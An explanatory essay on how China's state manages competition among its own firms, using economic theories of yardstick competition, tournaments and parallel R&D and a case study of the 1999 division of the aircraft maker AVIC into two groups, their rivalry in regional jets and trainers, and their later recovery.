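# How China manages competition among its own aviation and AI firms

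## How a one-party state owns firms and sets them against each other

China's central government owns about a hundred very large industrial companies and decides how many of them compete in each industry. It has split monopolies into rivals, joined rivals into monopolies and told firms which products they may make. The government divided the state aircraft maker, AVIC, into two groups in 1999 and merged them again in 2008. In artificial intelligence, where many of the leading Chinese firms are private, it began in 2017 to choose favoured firms and assign each a field. Managed competition is a useful name for rivalry among firms whose number, fields, funding or survival the state decides or strongly shapes.

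Beijing's options for managing its AI developers, and what it might gain or lose by combining them, depend partly on older questions about what the state owns, whom it can appoint, and why any owner would pay two of its own companies to compete for the same customer.

### Ownership and appointments

A central state-owned enterprise is a company that belongs to the central government, and the Party and government appoint its top managers. Since 2003, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) has held the government's ownership rights in most of the large ones outside finance. *Firm Control* (Leutert 2018) counts 189 firms in SASAC's first portfolio and 97 at the end of 2017. The official list of July 2025 had 100 (Leutert and Zhu, *Red and Green?*, 2026). These firms held more than 95 trillion yuan in assets at the end of 2025 (TMTPost, *China's Central SOEs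 See Assets Exceeding 95 Trillion Yuan*, 2026). The statute on state-owned assets dates from 2008, and the legislature gave a revision its first reading in April 2026, according to the legislative tracker NPC Observer.

In each central group, SASAC usually owns directly only the company at the top of a large pyramid. Below it are listed firms, joint ventures, finance companies, factories and research institutes. The average central group had 82 subsidiaries in 2003 and 408 in 2016, according to figures collected by Leutert and Zhu. An order to split or merge groups takes effect at the top of the pyramid, and the design offices and factories lower down may carry on much as before, with the same staff and the same rivals.

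Who appoints a firm's head depends on the head's rank. The heads of SASAC's largest and most strategic firms, of which there were 53 when Xi Jinping took over in 2012, rank with vice-ministers. The Party's personnel office, the Central Organisation Department, chooses these heads together with higher Party bodies. SASAC chooses the heads of the remaining firms, who rank one step lower. The environmental-services group CECEP (2022) attributed the appointment of its new general manager in 2022 to a notice from SASAC's Party committee. Leutert and Zhu note that the boards of these companies lack authority to select or assess senior executives or to set their pay.

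The party-state can move a manager from one company to another as a ministry moves an official. Leutert found 14 direct transfers between the top posts of core firms in the ten years under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, and 19 in Xi's first five years. She reads the rise as a sign of tighter central control. Corruption cases may explain some of it, since they removed 12 heads of core firms in those five years, against two under Hu, and their posts had to be filled. The transfers have continued. Bao (2024), in *The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) Announces Personnel Changes*, reported a June 2024 reshuffle of 21 leaders at 12 central firms, in which the heads of three firms changed places. Pang Xiaogang began at China Southern Power Grid, rose to general manager of State Grid, the country's other grid company, and in October 2025 became a deputy head of SASAC,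 which owns both, according to Yicai's *State Grid GM Is Named Deputy Head of China's SASAC*.

Each year SASAC grades these executives from A to E on financial results. In strategic industries it also judges them on their contribution to national security and on the state projects they carry out. A manager can therefore lose money and still satisfy the owner. Each firm's Party committee discusses major decisions before the board votes on them, and company charters have included this step since 2017.

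Despite all this, the firms don't always obey. Leutert herself warns against treating them as simple tools of the state, and *Giganto-capitalism*, a Lowy Institute commentary from around the start of 2015, mentions state steel companies that openly defied orders to consolidate.

### Weapons buyers and private firms

SASAC owns the companies that build China's fighters, while the armed forces buy the aircraft. The military's General Armament Department oversaw weapons buying from 1998 until the reorganisation that began in late 2015 replaced it. A civilian commission known as State COSTIND supervised the defence industry until 2008. *A New Direction for China's Defense Industry* (2005), a monograph by Evan Medeiros and colleagues at RAND, lists the relation between the two bodies among the built-in constraints on reform. So the head of an aircraft company had to satisfy an owner, a personnel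 office, a regulator and a customer, which were all part of the same state but did not necessarily have the same goals.

The customer has the most obvious interest in competition between suppliers. An air force with only one supplier cannot take its business elsewhere, and it learns about delays and costs mostly from that supplier. A second supplier gives it another bid and another opinion on what is technically possible.

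The Party's appointment system does not cover private technology companies. Founders and investors own them, their boards choose the chief executives, and no Party department can send a chief executive to run a competitor. Chinese company law does require private companies to accommodate Party organisations, and state funds hold shares in some of them. But the state has more power over these companies through indirect means. It grants and withholds licences, writes the rules on data and algorithms, buys products and steers bank credit. It can also stop a share sale, as regulators did in November 2020 when they suspended the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin.

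The government can do a private firm great harm with these powers, but they are less suited to merging two private firms. With AVIC the government was rearranging its own property, whereas to merge two private companies it would have to persuade or pressure the shareholders, or buy them out, and then keep engineers who are free to leave. This difference is easy to miss when people talk about "national champions", because the term covers any firm the state favours as its leader in an industry, whoever owns it.

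### The instruments

Splitting and merging companies are the most visible ways to change how much they compete, and planners have done both in the same industries. Planners complain that competition leads to duplication. According to the Lowy Institute, sources close to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told reporters around 2014 that state firms were "increasingly fighting among each other" and wasting money. The same sources suggested cutting the number of central firms from 112 to between 30 and 50. A decade later there were still 100, so talk in Beijing of large-scale consolidation is weak evidence that it will happen.

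A less conspicuous way for the state to limit competition is to leave two companies separate but assign them different fields, such as fighters and helicopters, or speech recognition and self-driving cars. If it splits a company in two and gives each half its own field, it creates two smaller monopolies, so the number of firms in an industry is a poor measure of competition in it.

Procurement contests, by contrast, can create rivalry without any change of ownership. A buyer can ask two design institutes for competing proposals and give the production run to one of them, even if both belong to the same group. Where firms need a licence to operate, as in mobile telephony, the state sets the number of competitors by deciding how many licences to issue. It can also influence that number through state banks and government-backed funds, either keeping a second firm alive with cheap credit or letting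 it shrink by lending to its rival.

The Party can also strengthen or weaken rivalry more subtly, through managers' careers. An executive who expects promotion for beating a rival will try to beat it, but one who may be running that rival next year has reason to hold back. The Party has moved executives between competing telephone companies. Leutert and Zhu also observe that transfers can prepare for a merger.

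### Comparing costs

A state with one aircraft maker has trouble judging how well it is run. If the aircraft cost too much, the managers may be slack or aircraft may be hard to build, and the state depends on those same managers to know which. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed that the regulator of a monopoly pay it a price based on the costs of similar firms, ignoring its own. Managers then keep whatever they save and cannot pass on whatever they waste, because their firm's costs do not affect its price. Shleifer showed that in equilibrium each firm cuts costs to the socially efficient level. The firms need not sell to the same customers, and the method extends to firms that differ, provided the regulator can observe the differences.

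The comparison has to be fair, though, and Maskin, Qian and Xu (2000) worked out what that requires in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form*. They contrasted the Soviet economy, which Moscow ran through specialised ministries for industries such as steel and mining, with the Chinese economy, which Beijing ran largely through provinces that each made a bit of everything. Any manager's result depends on both effort and luck. If two managers face similar luck, comparing their results removes much of the noise, so their superior can reward effort more accurately. Regions are a better basis for incentives than ministries when Var(εA | εB) is smaller than Var(ε1 | ε2), that is, when the variation in region A's luck that remains unexplained once region B's is known is smaller than the variation in industry 1's luck that remains unexplained once industry 2's is known.

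Data from 520 Chinese state enterprises fitted that condition. In 44 of 63 comparisons among provinces, both regional variances were smaller than the corresponding industrial ones, and in none were both larger. Maskin and colleagues also found that provinces which climbed the growth rankings between 1976 and 1986 tended to gain Party Central Committee seats per head over nearly the same decade. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because it covers 27 provinces over one decade and starts just after the Cultural Revolution, when purges had distorted the list of seats.

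The lesson applies fairly directly to companies. An owner can judge two firms against each other if they build the same kind of aircraft. This is harder if one builds fighters and the other builds transports, just as Soviet planners had trouble comparing steel with mining. With only two firms, the owner has no one else to compare either of them with, so a tacit agreement between them not to work hard would make the comparison unreliable.

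### Prizes for coming first

An owner may not need to measure costs at all if it can see who did better. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, the working paper behind a much-cited article of 1981, analysed pay that depends only on rank. Two contestants each produce an output equal to their skill, μ, plus luck. The better output earns a prize W1 and the other earns W2, and the margin of victory is irrelevant. Each contestant invests in skill until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to expected winnings. When the two are evenly matched, that point is

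(W1 − W2) × g(0) = C′(μ),

where C′(μ) is the marginal cost of skill and g(0) measures how much a small improvement raises the chance of winning. The size of the prizes does not appear in the equation, only the gap between them. Where luck plays a large part, g(0) is small and the gap has to be wider to draw out the same investment. Lazear and Rosen used the result to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president. The president has not become three times as able overnight, but the prospect keeps every vice-president working.

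Rank contests suit cases where it is easier to rank competitors than to measure their output. Fighter design seems to be one, since an air force may struggle to put a yuan value on a design but still be able to tell which of two prototypes flies better. The prize can be a production contract for the institute or a promotion for the person in charge.

It is less certain how strongly promotion motivates the heads of Chinese state firms. Their official retirement age is 60, and Chinese commentators use the term "59 phenomenon" for the risks that some officials take in a last attempt at promotion. Others near the end of their careers do as little as possible. Leutert and Zhu found that the heads of central power companies stayed in post longer than other officials and were under-represented in the top political bodies. Many of them may have had little chance of another promotion. Contracts are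 probably the more dependable incentive, because an institute still needs them after its head retires.

### Insurance against one design failing

The remaining reason for wanting rivals is that two honest, hard-working teams may choose different designs, and nobody can tell beforehand which will work. Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that the US Air Force should pay for parallel projects when it sought a large technical advance, it was very unsure which approach was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

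Nelson later illustrated the point with a fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011) works through the calculation in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two prototypes, and only the better one developed further, the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months. The second prototype pays for itself because it makes the air force less likely to end up with a bad design. The saving depends on dropping the worse design after the inexpensive prototype stage, because paying to develop both aircraft fully would wipe it out.

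A hypothetical example shows when a second team is worth funding. Suppose one team costs 10 billion yuan and has a 50% chance of producing a working engine. Adding an equally capable, independent team for another 10 billion raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 75%, because both fail only a quarter of the time. The second team's expected benefit therefore exceeds its cost only if a working engine is worth more than 40 billion yuan (10 billion ÷ 0.25).

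The teams might share a weakness, such as needing an alloy that Chinese mills may not be able to make. Each team's chance of success is still 50%, but they are now more likely to fail together, so the second team provides less insurance.

| Chance that the shared obstacle defeats both teams | Chance that at least one team succeeds | Engine value above which the second team pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 40 billion yuan |
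| 20% | 68.75% | about 53 billion yuan |
| 40% | about 58% | 120 billion yuan |
| 50% | 50% | never |

In the last row, the obstacle accounts for every failure, so the teams all succeed or all fail, and spending the second 10 billion does not raise the chance of success. The number of teams is therefore a poor measure of how well a state has insured itself against failure. Two AI laboratories that train similar models on the same scarce chips share the risk of losing that supply, however fiercely they compete for users.

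The state could also try one team at a time, an option Scherer thinks Nelson neglected. In the invented case, it could fund one team and start the other only if the first fails. The chance of eventual success is still 75%, but the expected cost falls from 20 billion to 15 billion, and the second attempt is worth making whenever the engine is worth more than 20 billion. The drawback is delay. In Nelson's fighter example, trying up to three prototypes in sequence lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but raises the expected time to 65.7 months. Parallel teams make sense when the owner is in a hurry, as the United States was in 1942 when it backed five ways of making bomb material.

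### Why rivalry may lack force

All of this assumes that firms suffer when they lose. The Hungarian economist János Kornai spent much of his career explaining why, in socialist economies, they often did not. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), he describes a firm's budget constraint as soft when somebody else, typically the state, will cover the gap between its spending and its earnings, through help such as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more likely managers think a rescue is, the softer the constraint, and the less attention they pay to prices and costs.

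Officials have their own reasons to keep rescuing state firms. *Soft Budget Constraints and State Capitalism* argues that bureaucrats who supervise a failing firm prefer to keep it afloat and hope for a recovery, because selling it would mean admitting a loss that would count as their failure. Leutert and Zhu cite estimates from 2020 that more than a third of Chinese state-owned firms, central and local together, were losing money, so many had evidently stayed open despite their losses.

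Soft budgets weaken each motive for rivalry in a different way. A yardstick price no longer pushes a firm to cut costs if the firm can cover the excess with a loan it will never repay. In a tournament, bailing out the loser narrows the gap between the winner's prize, W1, and the loser's, W2. In Lazear and Rosen's model, both contestants then invest less, including the eventual winner. With parallel designs, the weaker project may keep its factory, staff and ministry patron indefinitely, leaving the state to pay for two complete programmes when it meant to pay for two prototypes.

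The softness of the budget constraint varies across firms and over time. Between 1998 and 2000 the government merged thousands of state enterprises or let them go bankrupt, and employment in the sector fell drastically, as Holz (2018) recounts. Beijing can evidently let state firms fail when it wants to. But the giants under SASAC have usually exited through mergers, which leave most of the losing side's workforce and plants in place under a new name. A manager at such a firm has some reason to fear for his post if a rival wins, but much less reason to fear that the organisation will disappear.

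## The 1999 division of AVIC into two groups

In the late 1990s, AVIC had about 500,000 employees and a monopoly on building China's military aircraft. But according to RAND, 80% of its revenue in 1997 came from products outside aviation. On 1 July 1999, the government divided it into AVIC I and AVIC II, which officials said would compete with each other.

### Losses, remote factories and an unhappy customer

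AVIC shared its troubles with the whole defence industry, which lost money for eight years running from 1993, according to its own regulator. Orders had collapsed after Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, put the military last among his "Four Modernisations". The government encouraged arms factories to find civilian customers, with mixed success. The fighter plant in Chengdu began producing washing machines and equipment for making cardboard boxes. Arms exports helped for a while, peaking at over $1 billion in 1987, but demand fell once Iran and Iraq stopped fighting, and the poor performance of Iraq's Chinese weapons in the 1991 Gulf War put off other buyers.

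Many of the factories were also in the wrong place. In the 1960s and 1970s, under a policy named after the "Third Line" of defence, Mao Zedong moved defence plants deep into the interior and built duplicates of others there, so that China could keep making weapons if the United States or the Soviet Union invaded. The sites were far from suppliers and existing towns, so the state had to build housing, schools and hospitals as well as workshops. Planners also split single enterprises across several locations, which made it hard to move parts between workshops. A generation later the industry still had too many plants, and struggled to persuade good engineers to live near them.

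In the 1980s and 1990s the state paid weapons manufacturers their costs plus 5%, which gave managers little reason to cut costs. A manufacturer would earn 5 million yuan on an aircraft that cost 100 million to build, and cutting the cost to 80 million would reduce its profit to 4 million. Under Shleifer's yardstick rule, it would have kept the full 20 million saved if a comparable firm were still spending 100 million.

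Meanwhile, the armed forces were getting old designs late. The J-7 fighter, still in production in 2005, descends from the Soviet MiG-21 of the 1950s. Two more modern aircraft, the JH-7 fighter-bomber and the J-10 fighter, each took about two decades to develop. China's factories had particular trouble making turbofans, the engines that power modern combat aircraft, and the JH-7 had to use British ones. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, blames a Soviet-style habit of building whatever the aviation ministry's plants could already make, with little regard for what the forces needed. Workmanship was also so poor that in 1975 entire types of aircraft had to go back to their factories.

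In the 1990s China's military bought Su-27 fighters, submarines and destroyers from Russia. Mulvenon and Tyroler-Cooper (2009), in *China's Defense Industry on the Path of Reform*, call these purchases "a scathing indictment" of the country's arms makers. That seems fair, since Beijing had wanted self-reliance in weapons for decades and was now spending scarce foreign currency to bypass its own suppliers.

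### Changing the nameplate

Beijing had reorganised the industry many times before. An official history in Huanqiu's *中航集团正式成立 致力体制创新打造航空强国* (2008) counts 12 changes to the management of aviation between 1951 and 2008. The industry passed from one numbered machine-building ministry to another until 1982, when it got a ministry of its own. In 1988 the government merged that ministry with the one for space, and in 1993 it separated them again and turned the aviation half into a company, AVIC.

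RAND describes the reorganisations of the 1980s and early 1990s as "largely cosmetic". Ministries that Beijing merged usually kept working separately, and those it split stayed close. When a civilian ministry was split, officials sometimes divided the headquarters compound down the middle. When one became a company, the minister became the "general manager" and much of the staff carried on as before. In some cases the main physical change was a new nameplate on the gate. RAND's evidence comes from civilian ministries, and it only infers that the defence ministries behaved the same way. But AVIC did keep acting much like a ministry after 1993. It made policy and regulated its industry as well as running factories, and the state still covered its subsidiaries' losses.

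### A buyer with its own money

The 1998 reforms began with how the military bought its weapons. Until then, the old COSTIND answered to both the government and the military. It helped manage the arms companies day to day and also had great influence over what the armed forces bought from them. The companies' interests usually came first, according to RAND, and the military sometimes had to accept weapons it did not need and could not use.

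In March 1998 the national legislature abolished COSTIND and gave its name to a purely civilian commission, State COSTIND, which would plan and regulate the industry but had no money to buy weapons. A month later the military set up the General Armament Department, combining the old COSTIND's purchasing role with the equipment offices of other military departments. It controlled the procurement budget and was responsible for each weapon from early research to retirement. The change also added a senior officer responsible for equipment to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

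RAND thought the new reforms went deeper than the old ones mainly because the government now separated the people who bought weapons from the people who built them. Earlier reorganisations had moved the producers around and left the procurement system largely alone. The government also changed the ministries and the companies at the same time, and followed up with detailed rules. In 2002 Jiang Zemin, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, signed new procurement regulations intended partly to speed up the introduction of competitive bidding. Companies also had far more money to bid for, as the official budget for military equipment rose from 5 billion yuan in 1990 to 64.8 billion in 2003.

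RAND was cautious in its conclusions because Beijing had often announced reforms and then failed to carry them out, and the General Armament Department and State COSTIND were soon competing for influence. The military, as the buyer, also had trouble monitoring the factories. It relied on resident military representatives to check quality and contracts, but there were too few of them, many lacked technical training, and those who stayed at one plant for years tended to side with it.

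### Five corporations become ten

In July 1999, the Chinese government divided each of its five big defence corporations in two. The five covered nuclear technology, aviation, space and missiles, shipbuilding, and ground weapons.

AVIC's own plan had gone to the State Council, China's cabinet, in February, and Flight International, a trade magazine, reported that Beijing hoped to complete the split by the end of April. Flight International (1999), citing the state newspaper *China Daily*, reported that the official aims were to "break up monopolies and foster a fair market economy mechanism" and to help turn round large loss-making state firms by the end of 2000. The split was expected to follow the model of the oil industry, which the government had divided into two vertically integrated companies the year before. AVIC's president, Zhu Yuli, said the two aviation groups would "compete and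 co-operate".

Officials had different kinds of competition in mind. Premier Zhu Rongji wanted it to be "moderate". Liu Jibin, the head of State COSTIND, said that the government was dividing each corporation into two groups of roughly equal capability, and that "proper competition" would make both more efficient. According to a Chinese account of the space and missile pair, however, those companies would compete in their organisation and working methods rather than in their products. RAND remarks that one might try to improve two government offices this way. Mulvenon and Tyroler-Cooper write that the division was also meant to let one group in each pair concentrate on defence and the other on civilian work, though they add that the line often blurred in practice.

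These purposes pull in different directions, since a weapons specialist and a civilian one have few customers to fight over.

### Who received what

The division of the aircraft industry looked fairly even by number of employees. Jeziorski, reporting from Beijing for Flight International in 1999, described what each group received.

| | AVIC I | AVIC II |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 281,000 | 220,000 |
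| Enterprises, including research institutes | 104 | 79 |
| Research institutes | 31 | 3 |
| Main aviation products | Fighters, other military and civil aircraft, trainers, air-to-air missiles | Helicopters, Q-5 attack aircraft, K-8 trainer, Y-8 transport, light aircraft |

AVIC I had 56% of the workforce but 91% of the research institutes. It also received nearly all the combat aircraft, with the main exception of the Q-5, an attack aircraft already three decades old. An air force looking for a new fighter could hardly have seen the two as the groups of equal capability that Liu described.

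Cui De Gang, an AVIC II executive, estimated that only about 11% of the group's business was in aerospace, with the rest in cars, construction and textiles. According to RAND, it sold 184,000 cars and motorcycles in 1999, including more than half of all minicars sold in China. AVIC I also had plenty of civilian business, so the difference was one of degree. But AVIC II's annual profits would depend much more on demand for small, cheap cars than on its helicopter work.

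In 1998, the year before AVIC was divided, its two major civil aircraft projects collapsed. One was a programme to build McDonnell Douglas airliners in China, and the other was a plan to develop a 100-seat jet with Airbus. A large airliner programme might have given the two new groups something to compete for outside the military. Without one, Jeziorski wrote, they could only hope for more subcontracting work from Boeing and Airbus.

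### "I do not know how we will compete"

Tang Xiaoping, AVIC I's director-general for marketing and international co-operation, said, "Frankly, I do not know how we will compete." He pointed out that the two companies concentrated on different products, and he expected "special relationships" with the General Armament Department to remain important in military contracts.

Tang was no more hopeful about civil aircraft. The government had traditionally allocated them to airlines with little thought for what the airlines needed, so a manufacturer gained little by building a better aircraft than its rival. In a current example from FlightGlobal, the magazine's website, the aviation authorities had assigned two Chinese-assembled MD-90 airliners to Shenzhen Airlines, which did not fly the type and did not want them. Tang sympathised with the airline but said that only the government could change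 the system.

Cui was more optimistic. He thought the groups would compete mainly in "economic performance", and told Jeziorski, "If one gets rich, it will push the other company to work harder." He was describing something like yardstick competition. If SASAC's predecessors in Beijing saw AVIC II making money while AVIC I lost it, AVIC I's managers would have to explain why.

The companies' managers would also have had some good excuses, since the state could not reasonably blame them for the whole wage bill when it decided how many workers they could dismiss. Observers quoted by FlightGlobal complained that the split had produced two bloated state companies that could not restructure without official approval. Tang said that AVIC I would need the State Council's consent to reduce its workforce, though it planned to sell smaller plants and turn others into joint ventures. Cui expected AVIC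 II to merge some factories and offer early retirement.

It was also unclear who would run the factories. RAND lists greater independence for individual enterprises among the aims of the reform, and in 2005 it described the two groups as holding companies that left daily operations to their subsidiaries. Tang, by contrast, said in 1999 that AVIC I and AVIC II would take over the plants' property and remove their autonomy so that head office could co-ordinate them better. There was a case for either approach, since strong head offices might close duplicate Third Line workshops that would not close voluntarily, and independent plants might bid against one another for work on parts and subsystems.

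### A shared export company

AVIC I and AVIC II also shared ownership of the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), which had handled AVIC's foreign trade. Each group owned half, according to FAS. Cui said that after the split the groups no longer had to use CATIC for imports and exports.

Joint ownership of CATIC weakened the two groups' rivalry abroad. When CATIC profited from exporting an AVIC II trainer, half the profit belonged to AVIC I, so each group gained a little from the other's success. Joint ownership may also have let each group learn about the other's customers and prices. Beijing had some reason to like this arrangement, since two Chinese sellers undercutting each other in a small foreign market would have cost the state money whichever of them won. CATIC's foreign contacts would also have been awkward to divide.

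The two groups also shared a headquarters compound in Beijing. When RAND's researchers visited in September 2003, they found the offices of one group scattered among those of the other. This proves little by itself, since many real competitors have offices close together, but it looks a lot like the earlier reorganisations in which officials divided a ministry by dividing its buildings.

### Where the groups could compete

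Both groups made turboprop transports and trainers, and both had factories for engines and airborne equipment. But AVIC I's Y-7 transport had two engines, while AVIC II's Y-8 was larger and had four, and RAND doubted that the two competed directly. It thought the groups might be competing over radars, avionics and other subsystems, but could point to no clear case.

The two groups were closer to being each other's suppliers of engines than competitors. According to RAND's list of manufacturers, AVIC I had the main producers of jet engines for combat aircraft, while AVIC II had all the makers of turboprops and of turboshafts, the engines that drive helicopters. AVIC I therefore had no turboprop factory of its own for the Y-7 and would have to buy engines from AVIC II or from abroad. AVIC II in turn relied on an AVIC I plant in Shenyang for the turbojets in the Q-5, its only attack aircraft.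 Each group could have delayed the other's aircraft by delivering engines late, but this would not have fostered fair competition.

The General Armament Department had its own budget and a clear interest in making suppliers compete, but for most types of aircraft it could buy from only one group. If it disliked AVIC I's fighters, it could not turn to AVIC II, which had no modern fighter and only three research institutes to develop one. For the same reason, the split provided little insurance against a failed design, and Russia was still the most credible alternative supplier.

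Cui hoped that the groups would spur each other on through their financial results, but different outside events affected each group, which is the problem Maskin and colleagues identified. AVIC I's results depended heavily on military orders and difficult development programmes, while AVIC II's rose and fell with the minicar market. If AVIC II did better one year, its managers might have worked harder, or Chinese families might have bought more cars. An owner could adjust for some of these differences, as Shleifer suggested, but with only two firms and so little business in common, it would have had to guess how much to adjust.

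The comparison would have worked better for the tasks the groups shared. Both had to deal with surplus workers, old debts and Third Line plants, and SASAC's predecessors could at least see which group was making faster progress. One group could also copy a method that had worked for the other. These gains would have helped an industry in this condition, although they have little to do with getting a better fighter.

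Beijing put both of its established fighter plants, in Chengdu and Shenyang, in AVIC I, so any contest between two Chinese fighter designs would take place inside one company. If creating rival fighter builders had been its priority, it could have given each group one plant and the engineers who designed that plant's aircraft. Perhaps planners wanted to avoid paying to duplicate everything, or thought that combat aircraft would be easier to manage within one group.

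## What the two aviation groups did, and why they were merged in 2008

A little over a year after the split, FlightGlobal found hardly any evidence that the aircraft industry had changed. Some industry observers insisted that the two groups were serious rivals for both military and civil business, but the magazine named no contract that both had bid for. Over the next eight years, the aircraft the two groups had to offer roughly overlapped in two fields, regional jets and advanced trainers.

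### Regional jets

Around 2000, both groups were looking for foreign partners to help them build regional jets, the small airliners that connect minor cities with the main airports. Ionides reported in *Embraer expected to seal strategic joint venture with AVIC II* that AVIC II wanted an aircraft with 30 to 50 seats and AVIC I wanted one with more than 70.

The government first raised taxes on small imported airliners, from 7% to 23% in late 2000, according to FlightGlobal. Embraer, a Brazilian manufacturer, had conditional agreements to sell 20 jets to China Southern and 10 to Wuhan Airlines, but Chinese officials withheld approval until both deals lapsed. Embraer had already built some of the jets in Brazil. Many observers linked the delays to Chinese plans to build regional jets at home.

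Embraer responded by agreeing with AVIC II in December 2002 to assemble the 50-seat ERJ-145 in Harbin. Embraer owned 51% of the $25 million venture, and two AVIC II subsidiaries owned the rest. China Economic Review's *Brazilian jet agreement* noted that news of the government's approval came soon after AVIC I announced it would spend 5 billion yuan on a larger jet of its own. That jet became the ARJ21.

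AVIC II had also approached Embraer's Canadian rival, Bombardier, but Bombardier declined because it saw more demand in China for larger aircraft. Bombardier then signed a tentative agreement with AVIC I to assemble 70- and 86-seat jets at a Shanghai factory that had stood idle since 2000. FlightGlobal called the deal sensitive because AVIC I was supposed to be developing its own aircraft of nearly the same size. So the two groups were at least competing for foreign partners.

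The two groups hardly competed for airline customers. The ARJ21 was to have 79 to 99 seats, and an airline that could fill it had little use for a 50-seater. *Embraer in China*, a Darden business-school case study, describes the ARJ21 as a direct competitor of the Embraer 190 family, which Embraer built in Brazil and exported to China. AVIC I was therefore competing with Embraer, AVIC II's foreign partner, and AVIC II earned nothing from the production of those aircraft.

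Harbin delivered its first jet in 2004 and had only two left to build by early 2006. That August the parent of Hainan Airlines rescued the plant with an order for 50 ERJ-145s, along with 50 E190s from Brazil. The plant's prospects were still poor. It could build 24 aircraft a year, and AIN (2008), an aviation trade publication, reported that Embraer expected Chinese demand for fewer than 100 jets of that size over the next decade. Harbin could have met that demand in about four years.

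Embraer wanted to switch the plant to the E190, but by then a new state company was backing China's large-aircraft programme and the ARJ21. A Brazilian news agency quoted an Embraer executive as saying that the Chinese saw Embraer as a competitor and that Beijing had not replied to its letter about the plan. Flight International reported that Embraer insisted talks were continuing, but they came to nothing. Harbin finished its last ERJ-145 in 2011, after about 40 aircraft, and then assembled five business jets before the partners decided in June 2016 to close the venture, according to *Embraer To Close Legacy 650 Assembly Facility in China* (Trautvetter, 2016). AVIC's Harbin aircraft factory continued its helicopter work.

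Chinese airlines, meanwhile, liked the E190, which Beijing would not let Embraer build in China. *Embraer's China joint venture nearly defunct* (Polek, 2011) reported that they had placed firm orders for 65 imported E190s by early 2011, and CAPA's *More success for the E-190 in China but still no local production* found that the E190 was outselling the ARJ21. AVIC I had planned to have the ARJ21 on sale by 2007, but the jet carried its first paying passengers in June 2016, the same month Embraer gave up on its Harbin venture.

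The government controlled who could build regional jets in China by setting taxes, granting approvals and leaving some requests unanswered. Weak demand also contributed to the end of the ERJ-145. Airlines in North America and Europe were retiring 50-seat jets because they burned too much fuel per passenger, and used ones were plentiful. Even without political obstacles, the Harbin plant would have needed a different aircraft to build.

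### Advanced trainers

The two groups competed more directly over trainers. The air force was receiving J-10s and Russian Su-27s, but its student pilots were learning on a two-seat version of the J-7, the Chinese descendant of the MiG-21. AVIC I's factory in Guizhou and AVIC II's Hongdu company in Nanchang each offered a replacement.

| | JL-9 (export name FTC-2000) | L-15 (air force name JL-10) |
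|---|---|---|
| Maker | Guizhou, AVIC I | Hongdu, AVIC II |
| First flight | December 2003 | 2006 |
| Flight controls | Mechanical | Electronic ("fly-by-wire") |
| Start of use at air force flight academies | 2015 | 2019 |

FlightGlobal's *Local manufacturers face tough competition* described the two companies' pitches at the 2004 Zhuhai air show, where Hongdu had only a full-size model to show. Tang Qi Rong, a senior engineer at Guizhou, admitted that China might choose Hongdu's L-15 but thought his own aircraft had the advantage because it was cheaper and already flying. Guizhou had also built about 200 advanced trainers, while Hongdu had built only simpler ones. In *Guizhou*, a short profile published before the merger, FlightGlobal gave a price of $5 million to $6.4 million and expected Beijing to choose between the two designs later that year.

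Tang was right at first. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2010) reported that the air force and navy were buying the JL-9, which cost several million dollars less than Hongdu's twin-engined L-15. StrategyPage is not the strongest source, but later reports are consistent with its account. The JL-9 entered air force service in 2011, and Hsu wrote in *China Needs Advanced Jet Trainers But L-15 Not Yet Confirmed* (2013) that the air force had apparently ordered only four L-15s, although it might need about 400 advanced trainers.

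The Shijiazhuang flight academy introduced Hongdu's JL-10 in 2019. Solen (2021), in *Initial Fighter Pilot Training in the PLA Air Force*, explains that the JL-9's mechanical controls kept it from imitating a modern fighter. A year after introducing the JL-10, the academy dropped the intermediate stage of training for new students in the unit that flew it. Solen estimates that this saved up to a year. He expects students on the JL-10 to finish their initial training, including officer training, in little more than five years. The air force had needed about ten at the start of the 2010s, although it had also made other reforms since then.

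The air force settled the contest by buying the cheap JL-9 first and the better L-15 afterwards, so neither manufacturer had to leave the business. It had some of the insurance that Nelson recommended, because the JL-9 was available while Hongdu was still working on the L-15. But it did not get Nelson's saving, because it kept both designs.

This is the best example of competition between the groups, but the split may not have caused it. Guizhou was already making trainers based on the MiG-21 and would have wanted a successor in any case. Hongdu's designers conceived the L-15 in the 1990s, according to Nanchang Hangkong University's *L-15*. The air force also seems to have placed its main orders for both aircraft after 2008, when AVIC owned both factories. Two design teams and a customer who could choose between them were enough to produce competition, whether or not the teams belonged to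 separate groups.

### Profits and new aircraft

The aviation industry's results improved after 1999. In *Remaking Cinderella*, his 2010 testimony to a US congressional commission, Tai Ming Cheung says the industry returned to profit in 2003, after more than a decade of losses, and set new earnings records every year after that. It also produced new aircraft, and air force officials boasted that Chinese companies had developed more than 90% of the 15 types in the 2009 National Day flypast.

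AVIC's main military customer also had much more money to spend. Its equipment budget grew about thirteenfold between 1990 and 2003, before adjusting for inflation. China spent 190.8 billion yuan on defence in 2003, according to China Daily's *China's National Defense in 2004* (2004), and roughly a third of that went on equipment. Some of the equipment money went to Russia, but an aircraft maker would almost certainly have benefited from such growth with or without a domestic rival.

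Other defence companies recovered at about the same time. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Defense Industrial Reform and the Navy* reports that the defence industry as a whole declared an end to its losses in 2002, and attributes this to cost-cutting, debt restructuring, new capital and a surge in orders. Debt restructuring and new capital are weak evidence that factories were better run. If a state bank forgives half of a company's loans, the company pays less interest and its profits rise, even if its workshops are as wasteful as before.

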